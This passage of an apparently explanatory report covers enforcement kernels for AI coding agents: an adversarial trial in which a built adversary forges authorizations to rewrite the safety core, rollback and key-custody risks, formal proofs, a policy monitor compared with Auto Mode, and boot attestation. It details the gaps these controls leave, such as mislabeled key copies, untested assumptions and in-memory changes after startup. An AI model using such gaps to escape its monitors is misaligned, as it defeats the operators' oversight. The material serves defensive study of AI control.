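Dobrin and Chmiel tested the kernel on a copy of their production system. They replaced the usual improvement process, which makes about ten changes and stops, with an adversary that kept trying to rewrite the safety-critical core. The core included the policy, the kernel and the component that submits changes for approval. The adversary could forge and replay the operator's authorizations, create its own signing keys and try to disguise which component it was changing. Between these attempts, it proposed harmless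 changes to other parts.

| Condition | Proposed changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, safety-critical core | 704 | All refused |
| Normal operation, other components | 296 | All allowed |
| Kill switch on, any component | 300, of which 91 were harmless | All refused |

The kill switch is a setting that reduces the system's permitted autonomy to zero. An earlier series of 6,240 authorization requests, including thousands of forgeries, also produced no bypass.

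The results show that the kernel could distinguish core components from others without blocking ordinary changes. They are weaker evidence that an agent cannot escape, because the recorded reason for all 704 refusals was that changes to the core require a signed approval. This shows that one rule worked reliably, but it shows less about how many different attacks the kernel would withstand. Dobrin and Chmiel describe the result as evidence about the attack types they tested, not as a proof that no bypass exists.

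The paper lists several other limits. The trial assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the sidecar's environment, and did not test either assumption. It recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the allowed changes were then saved. No outside team has attacked a live deployment. The kernel's code is public, but the trial ran inside a larger system, so outsiders cannot repeat it from the public code alone.

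The same people also designed the kernel, the system it governed and the adversary. An adversary built from their own list of attacks is unlikely to find one they overlooked. An agent that searches the kernel's code for new flaws would be a much harder test.

The kernel also has no detailed policy on which self-modifications are acceptable. It allowed the 296 changes because they were outside the core, regardless of how they affected the system's behavior. Ganesan's gate instead measures the effect of each edit on a few tasks. A system could use both checks.

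### What the machine-checked proof covers

Dobrin and Chmiel also proved part of the fail-closed property with automated tools. The first proof concerns a mathematical model of the checkpoints and states that, for every state σ,

gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ) ⇒ allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ)

If the system is set to fail closed, a request passes only when the kernel has allowed it and no communication error has occurred. A model can differ from the real program, so the second proof covers a function in the program itself.

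This function belongs to a circuit breaker, which decides whether to contact the kernel after recent failures. When the breaker is closed, requests go to the kernel. When it is open, they fail immediately until a waiting period ends. When it is half-open, one trial request may go through to test whether the kernel has recovered. The function's inputs are the breaker's state, whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way.

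That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible inputs. The proof covers all of them and shows, for example, that an open breaker never lets a request through during the waiting period. The developers also wrote an ordinary test that runs the same 12 cases, so the proof adds little for this function. The proof is useful in that it applies to the code that runs, but the function still depends on unproved code to read the clock and report the state correctly.

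Only ordinary tests cover the parts that decide whether an action is permitted, including policy evaluation, the creation and checking of signatures, and the structure of the log. An error in any of them could let a forbidden action through even if the proved function worked correctly.

### Code that nobody can repair

The Infinity Machine's kernel was immutable to the agent throughout, but its operator could change it. Ganesan rewrote the planet scorer four times and corrected several other kernel bugs. If the kernel had been immutable to everyone, its faulty scorers could not have been fixed.

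Nobody can make such corrections to the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts, called SecureROM, because it is part of the processor and read-only. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in SecureROM that let an attacker run any code during startup on every iPhone from the 4S to the X. In an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for software flaws, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion concluded that the only certain remedy was to replace the device.

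The damage was limited because an attacker needed to hold the phone and connect it to a computer, restarting the phone removed any changes, and a separate security chip still protected some of the data. But the flaw was permanent, and researchers found a similar one in later chips. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, researchers at the firm Paradigm Shift combined a fault in the USB controller with a configuration error in SecureROM. Newer chips appear to be configured correctly, so users again get the fix by buying new hardware.

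These cases support the usual practice of making only a small first piece of code permanent. That code can still have a flaw, but its small size makes one less likely.

### Updates as a way in

An update program has to be able to replace protected files, which makes it an attractive target. In September 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows Update Stack that attackers were already using, according to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026). The flaw involved "link following", in which an attacker replaces a file with a link to another file, and a privileged program opens that other file instead. It let someone with limited access to a machine, such as an agent with a shell would have, gain more.

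The basic protection is a digital signature. The supplier computes a hash of the new kernel and signs it with a private key. The machine checks the signature with the matching public key, which must be stored where the agent cannot replace it. Dobrin and Chmiel add signatures to the source code, a record of how the program was built, and a list of approved releases. A background program checks the running kernel against the list and raises an alert if it does not match an approved release, but the alert alone does not stop the kernel from running.

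A signature does not show that a release is current. Suppose version 7 of a kernel has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has a genuine signature, so an attacker who can offer it to the machine may be able to bring the flaw back. A version counter prevents this. The machine stores a number c, and accepts an update u only if

valid_signature(u) and version(u) ≥ c

After version 8 has started successfully, the machine raises c to 8 and stops accepting version 7. The counter must be stored where it can only increase, because an attacker who could reset it could run the old version again. Suppliers often use a separate security number for this check and raise it only when a release fixes a serious flaw, so operators can still go back to an earlier release if an ordinary update breaks something.

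The policy needs the same protection as the kernel, since an earlier version may permit an address that the operator has since removed. The agent's own files do not need this protection. The Infinity Machine keeps every earlier genome so that the operator can restore one, which is a safety feature because the genome has no authority over the kernel.

A counter also doesn't help if an attacker blocks the new version from arriving. One remedy is to give each release an expiry date, after which the kernel will not run. If the agent is not allowed to run without the kernel, a late update would then stop the agent's work.

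### Who holds the keys

Anyone with the signing key can change the kernel, so a claim that the kernel is immutable depends on how well that key is protected. Dobrin and Chmiel keep the operator's private key outside the kernel, for example in a hardware device that signs data without revealing the key. This protects against a compromised kernel, but their design cannot stop a dishonest operator from signing a malicious policy. It can expose that operator if someone checks the records.

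Threshold signing can. It divides the authority to sign among several people and requires a minimum number of them to take part, such as any two out of three. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, a single-key system would fail with a probability of 1%. A two-of-three system would fail with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. It also tolerates the loss of one key, which would otherwise make repair impossible. Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype of threshold signing but had not put it into production.

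The calculation is optimistic because the keys are rarely independent. If all three people use the same type of computer, one flaw may expose all three keys. The keyholders may also approve the same bad release because none of them has read the code. This risk grows when an agent helps to write the repair, which *L3M* would allow. The agent can then propose changes to the kernel without having access to the keys, so keeping the kernel fixed depends partly on human review.

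### How often the base needs repair

Shared custody and careful review both take time, and operators had less of it in 2026. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it was fixing about 100 a month. The company credits AI for much of the increase. Of the November flaws, 535 let an attacker who already had some access to a machine gain more. Such flaws are the most useful to an agent that shares an operating system with its monitor.

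Linux shows the same trend. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, reports that releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) on average, and release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. In July, the Linux team published 432 in two days. A security architect at Akamai responded that reviewing each one separately was becoming impractical, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). By September, Canonical had moved its Ubuntu version of Linux to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

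These figures overstate the danger in some respects. They count flaws that developers fixed, most of which had existed unnoticed, so the software has not suddenly become worse. Linux also assigns a CVE to almost any bug that might affect security. Some 95,000 flaws had been catalogued across all suppliers in 2026 by early November, but the US government's list of exploited flaws had grown by only 217, as Krebs on Security notes. Still, an operator usually can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use.

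Frequent repair also has risks, because each new version may behave differently from the last. Dobrin and Chmiel encountered this when they rewrote their kernel from Python to Rust. Before the switch, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions and got identical output, apart from fields such as timestamps that had to differ. Both versions also rejected all 17 types of attack in the same way. After the switch, a daily test against the live system still found nine differences that a smaller routine test had missed, including some in the kernel's decisions.

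Different parts of the trusted computing base therefore need to change at different rates. For the coding agent, a workable arrangement might be:

| Part | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, prompts and notes | The agent | At any time |
| Policy settings | The developer, from an account that the agent cannot use | Between tasks |
| Enforcement kernel | The supplier and the operator, who must both sign | At a release, with the agent stopped |
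| Virtual machine software and host operating system | Their suppliers | Every few weeks, or sooner for a serious flaw |
| First startup code | Nobody | Never, short of replacing the chip |

A small, well-tested enforcement kernel can stay the same for months, but the host operating system cannot, even though a flaw in it can break the policy just as completely. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* puts the Linux kernel at 40 million lines of code. An operator who relies on Linux must either accept frequent changes to the trusted computing base from people who have never seen the agent's policy or run with publicly known flaws.

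## Can the kernel be proved correct?

Researchers can prove that a kernel of around ten thousand lines does what its specification describes. They first did so for a complete general-purpose kernel in 2009, and AI has since made such proofs much cheaper. But anyone who relies on an enforcement kernel has to believe three separate claims. For the coding agent's rule about sending data, they are:

1. **The code meets its specification.** The kernel forwards a request only if the destination is on its list.
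2. **The specification expresses the policy.** The list contains the registry and nothing else, and "request" covers every way of sending data.
3. **The policy prevents the harm.** If data can go only to the registry, the developer's secrets are safe.

A computer can check a complete proof that the code meets its specification, but a person has to judge whether the specification expresses the policy. Whether the policy prevents the harm depends on the world outside the kernel. The coding agent's rule, for example, falls short because information could leak through package names.

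### Why size matters

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. They found 11 bugs in its 6,657 lines, or about 1.65 per thousand lines. If other kernels had the same rate, the totals would be:

| Kernel | Lines of code | Flaws at 1.65 per thousand lines |
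|---|---|---|
| A small enforcement kernel | 10,000 | About 17 |
| Linux | 40 million | About 66,000 |

The rate is only an assumption, and real rates vary widely. Any one computer runs only part of Linux, because much of the code is drivers for hardware the computer doesn't have. Most flaws are also useless to an attacker. If one in 50 would let an agent break its policy, the small kernel would have about a 29% chance of containing at least one such flaw, while all of Linux would contain about 1,300.

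Testing might find most of the 17 flaws in the small kernel, but it could not show that none remained. A proof can show that the kernel has no flaws of the kinds the specification rules out.

### What the seL4 proof states

seL4 is a microkernel, so only the most basic functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, run with full control of the processor. Device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that nearly all of the kernel's C code follows its specification. That is far more ambitious than the Unfireable Safety Kernel's proof, which covered one function with 12 possible inputs.

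The seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- The **abstract specification** gives the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel, without the details of how the kernel produces it.
- The **executable specification** adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The **C code** is the version that runs. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast.

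The connection between them is called refinement. Every run of a more detailed description must also be a possible run of the more abstract one:

runs(C code) ⊆ runs(executable specification) ⊆ runs(abstract specification)

If no run of the abstract specification does some forbidden thing, no run of the C code does it either. The team can therefore prove a safety property about the specification, which is simpler, and know that it holds for the code. Secrecy does not carry over so easily, because the C code may have fewer possible runs than the specification, and removing runs can create a leak, as in the earlier example of packages A and B.

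The team proved refinement function by function, showing that if certain conditions hold before a function runs, certain others hold afterward. About 80% of these properties concerned invariants, which are facts that must stay true as the kernel runs. For example, the kernel may keep a list of programs waiting to run, in which each entry points to the next and the previous one. One invariant is that these pointers agree. The team had to show that the functions that edit the list preserve this invariant, and that no other function in the kernel can accidentally damage the list. Every new feature can therefore require more work throughout the proof, so the effort of proving the kernel correct tends to grow faster than the code.

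Klein and colleagues designed the kernel to limit this work. The verified version ran on a single processor core, with interrupts mostly off while the kernel was working. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, the language closest to the processor's own instructions. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was itself 200,000 lines long. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, some of which went into new tools and research.

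The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work shortened this list. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's binary code, which the processor executes, correctly implements the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls and restricts information flow. Further proofs cover system initialization and more types of processor, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

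Several assumptions remain, and an agent's kernel would inherit them:

- **Hardware.** The processor and memory must behave as the proof's model of them does.
- **Boot code.** The code that starts the kernel must leave the machine in the state from which the proof begins.
- **Device access.** A disk or network controller can write to memory without going through the processor. A hostile driver could use one to overwrite the kernel, unless the hardware limits which addresses the controller can reach.
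- **Timing.** The information-flow proof does not cover what one program can learn from how long another takes, which leaves some of Lampson's covert channels open.

The proof also covers only the kernel's mechanism, not how people use it. Klein and colleagues moved memory allocation decisions into a program outside the kernel, so they had to prove that the mechanism works but not that the decisions are sensible. They point out that this program is still part of the trusted computing base. If the coding agent's developer used seL4 to isolate the virtual machine from the download service, there would be a proof of that isolation, but the download service could still forward project files to an attacker without contradicting any theorem about seL4.

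### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Verification has required years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this is no longer true.

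Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned such tests into formal specifications and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test individually. The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

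EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test entry points. They do not cover code that the tests never reach. They also concern programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design that most laptops and servers don't use. According to OpenNET, the proofs exclude problems caused by multithreading, code that a program loads while running, and hardware faults.

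For an enforcement kernel, "does not crash" is a weak guarantee, since a kernel that approved every request would satisfy it. Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard.

The xv6 project is a closer match for an enforcement kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed AI agents, mainly through Claude Code, to prove theorems about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. Their machine model includes eight processor cores, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. The proof therefore covers the boot code, the assembly code and the kernel's handling of devices, all of which seL4's 2009 proof assumed or avoided.

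One consequence of their main theorem is that an ordinary program, whatever it does, cannot corrupt the kernel's memory and can re-enter the kernel only through a single handler. These are versions of Anderson's first two requirements, tamper resistance and complete mediation, in the form of a theorem. Another result covers a sandbox that can run unverified programs. Such a program cannot modify any file, except one that was already open when the sandbox started. (Landlock has a similar exception.)

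| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 | 123 libraries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in compiled form | Compiled programs for 239 test entry points |
| Main property | The C code follows a full specification | The kernel always keeps its invariants, and certain commands produce only the correct output or a listed error | No crash or memory error on inputs below a size limit |
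| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines | About 180 million lines |
| Who wrote the proof | People | AI agents, under two researchers' direction | Claude |

The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the time to build its framework. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is about seven person-months, compared with 25 person-years for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the seL4 figure includes designing the kernel, and the xv6 team could build on a decade and a half of later research. The two researchers also did a substantial share of the work themselves. They planned the framework, helped design its layers, and wrote instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as their paper.

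The xv6 proof has about nine times as many lines per line of kernel code as seL4's. The extra length isn't a serious drawback, because a small program called a proof checker verifies the proof, so people don't have to read it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

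Faster proof-writing could also make verified kernels easier to repair. A proof applies to one version of the code, so after each fix people must update the proof or give up the guarantee. If AI can update the proof within days, operators may be able to fix the kernel promptly and keep the guarantee. Better proof-writing helps less with a host operating system thousands of times larger than xv6.

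The xv6 theorems still leave out some properties that an agent's kernel needs. They do not show that the system will ever produce an answer, which is a reasonable omission for a safety rule. More seriously, they do not show that one program cannot leak data to another, so a kernel that keeps all its invariants could still let the agent pass on a secret.

### Proving properties of a policy

*Tether*, which researchers at Google and two American universities published in November 2026, applies proof to the policy itself. It runs each of the agent's shell commands provisionally, holding file changes and network requests much as *Kairos* does, until the policy permits them. It also records the command's calls to the operating system, translates them into a short list of abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks these against the policy.

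The rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. The researchers proved several facts about every policy in this form. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's refusal, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. With a language model's help, they also proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy used in their tests.

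One invariant is that secret data never reaches the model. The policy has four levels of confidentiality, Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, and T is the combined label of everything the model has read. The claim is that if T starts at Sensitive or below, it stays there, however many actions the agent takes. The proof is by induction:

- Before the first action, T ⊑ Sensitive by assumption.
- Only reading a file or receiving network data changes T. The new value is T ⊔ ℓ, where ℓ is the label of the incoming data.
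- The policy refuses both actions if ℓ is Secret, so any data that arrives has ℓ ⊑ Sensitive.
- Joining two labels that are at or below Sensitive gives another label at or below Sensitive, so the claim still holds after the action.

This argument covers sequences of any length, including attacks that nobody has thought of, but it assumes that the labels and the abstract actions are accurate. In the sample policy, any file path that ends in "/id_rsa", a common name for a private key, counts as Secret. If the developer has saved a copy of the key as "backup.txt", the copy gets the default label, and the agent can read it even though the theorem still holds.

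The translator has no proof either. The researchers tested it by fuzzing and by having another model attack the system. Against the first version, 40% of the attacks succeeded, exposing gaps in the translator such as its failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. No attack succeeded against the third version. The trusted computing base also includes the host operating system, the network proxy and the software that runs Lean programs.

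The last of these has already failed once in another project. *Tether* relies on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in that runtime. The fuzzing also found an input that could stop the program from working, in a part that had no specification. The proofs covered neither the runtime nor that part.

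The researchers compared *Tether* with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, some of which contained a planted attack:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
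| Auto Mode, given *Tether*'s policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of *Tether*'s false alarms involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from commands that searched every file in a folder. Such a search opens any secret files there, so the monitor has to treat them as read by the agent.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which *Tether* could model every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or databases, although they found that stricter rules could block many of these. They also refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so it may produce more false alarms on unfamiliar work. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not respond to a refusal by trying something else.

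Some attacks, such as adding harmful code to a file that the agent may edit, break no data-flow rule. By the researchers' count, a language model would need to inspect the content of 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. Such attacks would still cause harm even if the kernel's code met its specification and the specification expressed the policy exactly.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

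In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending proof from single programs to everything a dangerous AI might try to control. They argued that people can control an AI much more capable than themselves only by relying on limits that no intelligence can overcome, namely mathematical proof and the laws of physics. Even a superhuman AI that could deceive its overseers could not produce a valid proof of a false statement.

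The proposal has two main components:

- **Proof-carrying code** is software that comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. The computer checks the proof before it runs the software and refuses to run it if the proof fails.
- **Provably compliant hardware** checks that an action meets formal rules before carrying it out, and its design includes protection against tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind drones, robots, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI.

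In effect, each such machine would contain a reference monitor for physical actions. It could also fail closed. Under one suggestion, AI chips would run only while they kept receiving digital tokens, so an AI would stop by default if people stopped issuing them.

People don't need to trust the AI that writes the code and the proof at all, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Omohundro gives the example of Metamath, a formal system for mathematics. A Python program of about 350 lines can check its 40,000 theorems in seconds. People would still have to trust the checker, the specification and the hardware.

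In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) went further and suggested that people should not deploy the most powerful neural networks at all. Instead, they would have the networks discover useful methods and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, then run only the programs. At the time, AI could produce both code and proof for 82% of test specifications in Dafny, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Claude's work on the 123 libraries and the xv6 proof both came less than a year later, and they make this part of the proposal look much more practical than it did in 2023.

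### Can people write the right specification?

Critics of the 2023 proposal doubted that people could specify what to prove, though they mostly accepted that AI would get better at proofs. One property under discussion was that an AI should refuse to help terrorists spread dangerous viruses. Nobody knows how to define "terrorist", "virus" or "help" as mathematical conditions on a program's output. Even "this picture shows a dog" has no useful formal definition, and the best available substitute is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. Proving that a program agrees with this network would still require trusting the network. Similarly, having an AI write the specification would require trusting that AI.

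Omohundro replied that coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that many useful specifications are short and reusable, such as requirements that a program never access memory outside its limits, run forever or expose private information. For physical dangers, he said people could convert the detailed safety rules that biological laboratories already follow into a form that machines can check. He agreed that choosing the rules is hard and thought it should become one of humanity's main activities.

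The reply is convincing for memory errors, because Claude has proved their absence on a large scale. It is much less convincing for private information, because of the earlier difficulties with secrecy and with words like "sensitive". Coarse rules also tend to block legitimate work.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the software verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They report that the difficulty has already shifted in this direction. An AI can formalize a program and find real bugs along the way without establishing that the program is correct.

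One way to check a specification is to test it against something people already trust. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The proof could not show that the description was accurate, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. An enforcement kernel's developer could similarly test a specification against requests that people have already approved or refused, but there is no standard definition of "sensitive" to compare against.

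### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

A proof about a drone or a chip covers only a mathematical model of it. Critics object that physical devices have worn parts, misleading sensors and owners who may open the case, and that no model includes everything that could matter. Tegmark and Omohundro's main answer is hardware that detects tampering and protects its cryptographic keys. Omohundro also suggests testing rules in detailed simulations of the equipment, with proofs that the simulation's code matches its design. But the proposal lists reliable sensors as an open problem and aims only to improve them. This is hard to reconcile with its promise of absolute guarantees, because even a perfectly enforced rule against flying near people fails if the drone's camera misses a person.

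Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of RISC-V, even though processors should be the easiest physical devices to model, since their makers design them to follow a written specification. Their theorems also assume that all processor cores see writes to memory in a consistent order. The RISC-V standard allows chips that reorder writes more freely, and the theorems would not guarantee the kernel's behavior on such a chip.

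An enforcement kernel for a coding agent avoids much of this difficulty because it handles files and network requests, which it can recognize without a camera. It still needs a processor that behaves as modeled, memory that keeps its contents, and some assurance that the machine has loaded the kernel the proof covers.

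## How does hardware hold the kernel in place?

Hardware can stop a machine from starting an altered enforcement kernel, and it can give a remote party signed evidence of which kernel started. Some processors can also protect a running kernel from the computer's operating system. A proof of the kernel's correctness depends on this support, because the proof does not apply to a different kernel that someone has put in its place on the disk. But the hardware only identifies and isolates the code, and does not check whether the code or its policy is good.

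### Starting from code that cannot change

When a computer powers on, its processor first runs the code at a fixed location. If that code is in read-only memory, no software can alter it. This first code is a root of trust, meaning that the machine relies on it without checking it, because nothing runs earlier that could check it.

Secure boot extends this protection to larger programs that suppliers need to update. The first code holds a public key, which it uses to check the firmware's signature before starting the firmware. If the check fails, it stops. The firmware then checks the loader, which finds and starts the operating system, and the loader checks the kernel. If an agent overwrote the kernel's file on the disk, the machine would not start the new version.

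Secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature. That includes an old kernel version with a known flaw, unless a version counter blocks it, and any other program the supplier has signed with the same key. Secure boot also gives remote machines no evidence of what started, so a company whose developers run coding agents on their own laptops cannot tell from its server which kernel a laptop has started or whether secure boot is on.

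Measured boot provides that evidence. Before each program starts the next, it computes that program's hash and records it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own memory and keys. Measured boot alone doesn't stop a machine with an altered kernel from starting, but the record will show the change.

### A record that only moves forward

The TPM keeps the record in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Apart from a reset, the only way to change a register is to "extend" it, according to 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company. Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, gives the rule, which for a component's hash is:

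new value = hash(old value followed by the component's hash)

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose every hash is a two-digit number. To compute each new value, the TPM writes the old value followed by the component's hash, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. In the first run, the machine loads firmware with hash 12, a loader with hash 45 and an enforcement kernel with hash 78. In the second, an attacker has altered the loader, so its hash is 46.

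| Component loaded | Register, approved loader | Register, altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware (12) | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Loader (45 or 46) | 1245 → 81 | 1246 → 82 |
| Enforcement kernel (78) | 8178 → **30** | 8278 → **33** |

The final value differs even though the enforcement kernel is the same in both runs. The altered loader can't hide the change, because the firmware recorded the loader's hash before starting it, and the loader controls only what the machine records after that.

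With the toy hash, that would let the loader cheat. It could report 75 as the kernel's hash instead of 78, because 8275 leaves a remainder of 30, the approved value. A real hash function prevents this. With SHA-256, a common one, finding an input that produces a chosen value would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

A final value of 33 shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of every component and its hash. The log needs no special protection because anyone can repeat the calculation from its entries and compare the result with the register. If the two differ, someone has edited the log.

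Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, recommend recording settings and credentials as well as code. This matters for an enforcement kernel because its policy file is part of the trusted computing base. By convention, even-numbered registers mostly hold code measurements and odd-numbered ones hold the associated settings, so an operator can change a setting without changing the expected value for the code. One register records the keys that secure boot used.

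The record of boot measurements depends on its first entry, which comes from code that no earlier measurement can verify. If that code is faulty or malicious, it can record the hash of approved firmware and start different firmware.

### Keys that depend on the record

UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes using these registers to validate the log of what has already happened and to make a permission depend on a register value calculated in advance.

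Suppose the coding agent's package registry requires an access token. The developer can store the token encrypted and have the TPM release the decryption key only when the register holds 30. If someone replaces the enforcement kernel, the machine still starts, but the register holds a different value. The token then stays encrypted and downloads fail, as they should on a machine without its approved kernel.

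Legitimate updates also change the value. Before each release, someone has to calculate the new value and tie the key to it, or the patched machine will lose its token too. Host operating systems now need patches every few weeks, and an operator who tires of repeating this work may leave the operating system out of the measurement. A flaw in the operating system could then expose the token without changing the register.

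### Remote attestation, message by message

Remote attestation lets a distant party check the record. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes the machine that provides the evidence, the verifier that judges it, and the relying party that acts on the judgment. In this example, the relying party is a company's code server, which gives a developer's laptop an access token only if the laptop is running the approved enforcement kernel.

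1. **Supplier to verifier.** Before any request, the kernel's supplier sends a signed list of reference values, which are the hashes that an unaltered machine should report.
2. **Verifier to laptop.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Laptop to verifier.** The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip. The laptop sends this signed statement, called a quote, with the log and a certificate for the key.
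4. **Verifier to code server.** The verifier checks the evidence and sends the result.
5. **Code server to laptop.** If the result is good, the server encrypts the token so that only the attested laptop can read it, and sends it.

In step 4, each check addresses a different kind of cheating:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the hardware manufacturer | Software that imitates a TPM |
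| The nonce is the one just sent | Replaying a report from before the machine was altered |
| The log's entries produce the signed register values | An edited log |
| The entries match the reference values | A genuine report of the wrong software |
| The certificate names the expected machine | A compromised laptop passing off a healthy laptop's report as its own |

The procedure fails closed if the relying party follows the IETF's default, which is to treat the machine as noncompliant until a good result arrives. The laptop gets no token if the report is missing, the signature is bad or the verifier is unreachable, so the server doesn't have to detect an attack or switch anything off.

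The report describes the software as it was at startup. Fedorkow and colleagues leave out the harder problem of continuously checking a running operating system's memory. If an attacker took over the kernel in memory an hour after startup, the registers would still hold the approved values, and a fresh quote would pass every check. The IETF also warns that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report.

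A machine-checked proof can help with this weakness. Attestation shows that the machine loaded a particular binary, and a theorem like the one for xv6 shows that no ordinary program can corrupt that binary's memory afterward. The combination works only if the proof covers everything with enough privilege to alter the kernel. If an enforcement kernel runs on top of Linux, the attestation report would contain a correct hash of Linux, but Linux's unknown flaws would remain.

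### Trusted execution environments

Secure boot and measured boot require every layer below the enforcement kernel to be sound. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes some of those layers from the trusted computing base. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) defines a TEE as an isolated region that the processor protects even from the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The processor encrypts the region's memory, so a cloud provider's administrator who copies it gets only ciphertext. The processor also measures the region's initial contents and can sign a report for a remote verifier.

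A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. An ordinary program can usually run in one without changes, since it still has a normal operating system. The host decides when the machine runs and carries its network and disk traffic, so it can stop the machine or delay its data. The host can't read or alter the machine's memory, as long as the processor's protection holds.

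An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the programs inside, which is why the coding agent runs in one. A confidential virtual machine also protects the programs inside from the host. It does not stop an agent inside from misusing its permissions. If the agent and the enforcement kernel share one confidential virtual machine, the hardware shields both from the cloud provider, but the kernel still needs protection from the agent.

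TEEs originally covered only the processor and its memory, while AI models usually run on separate graphics processors (GPUs). Suppliers have been extending the protection. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced additions across Google Cloud's range of confidential hardware in June 2026. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026) says the industry's focus has moved from confidential virtual machines to "confidential systems".

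### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

Bodea, Misono and colleagues designed one such system, Omega, specifically for AI agents that run on a cloud provider's computers (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). They assume that an attacker controls the provider's hypervisor, operating system, network and storage. Their prototype uses AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with confidential computing switched on.

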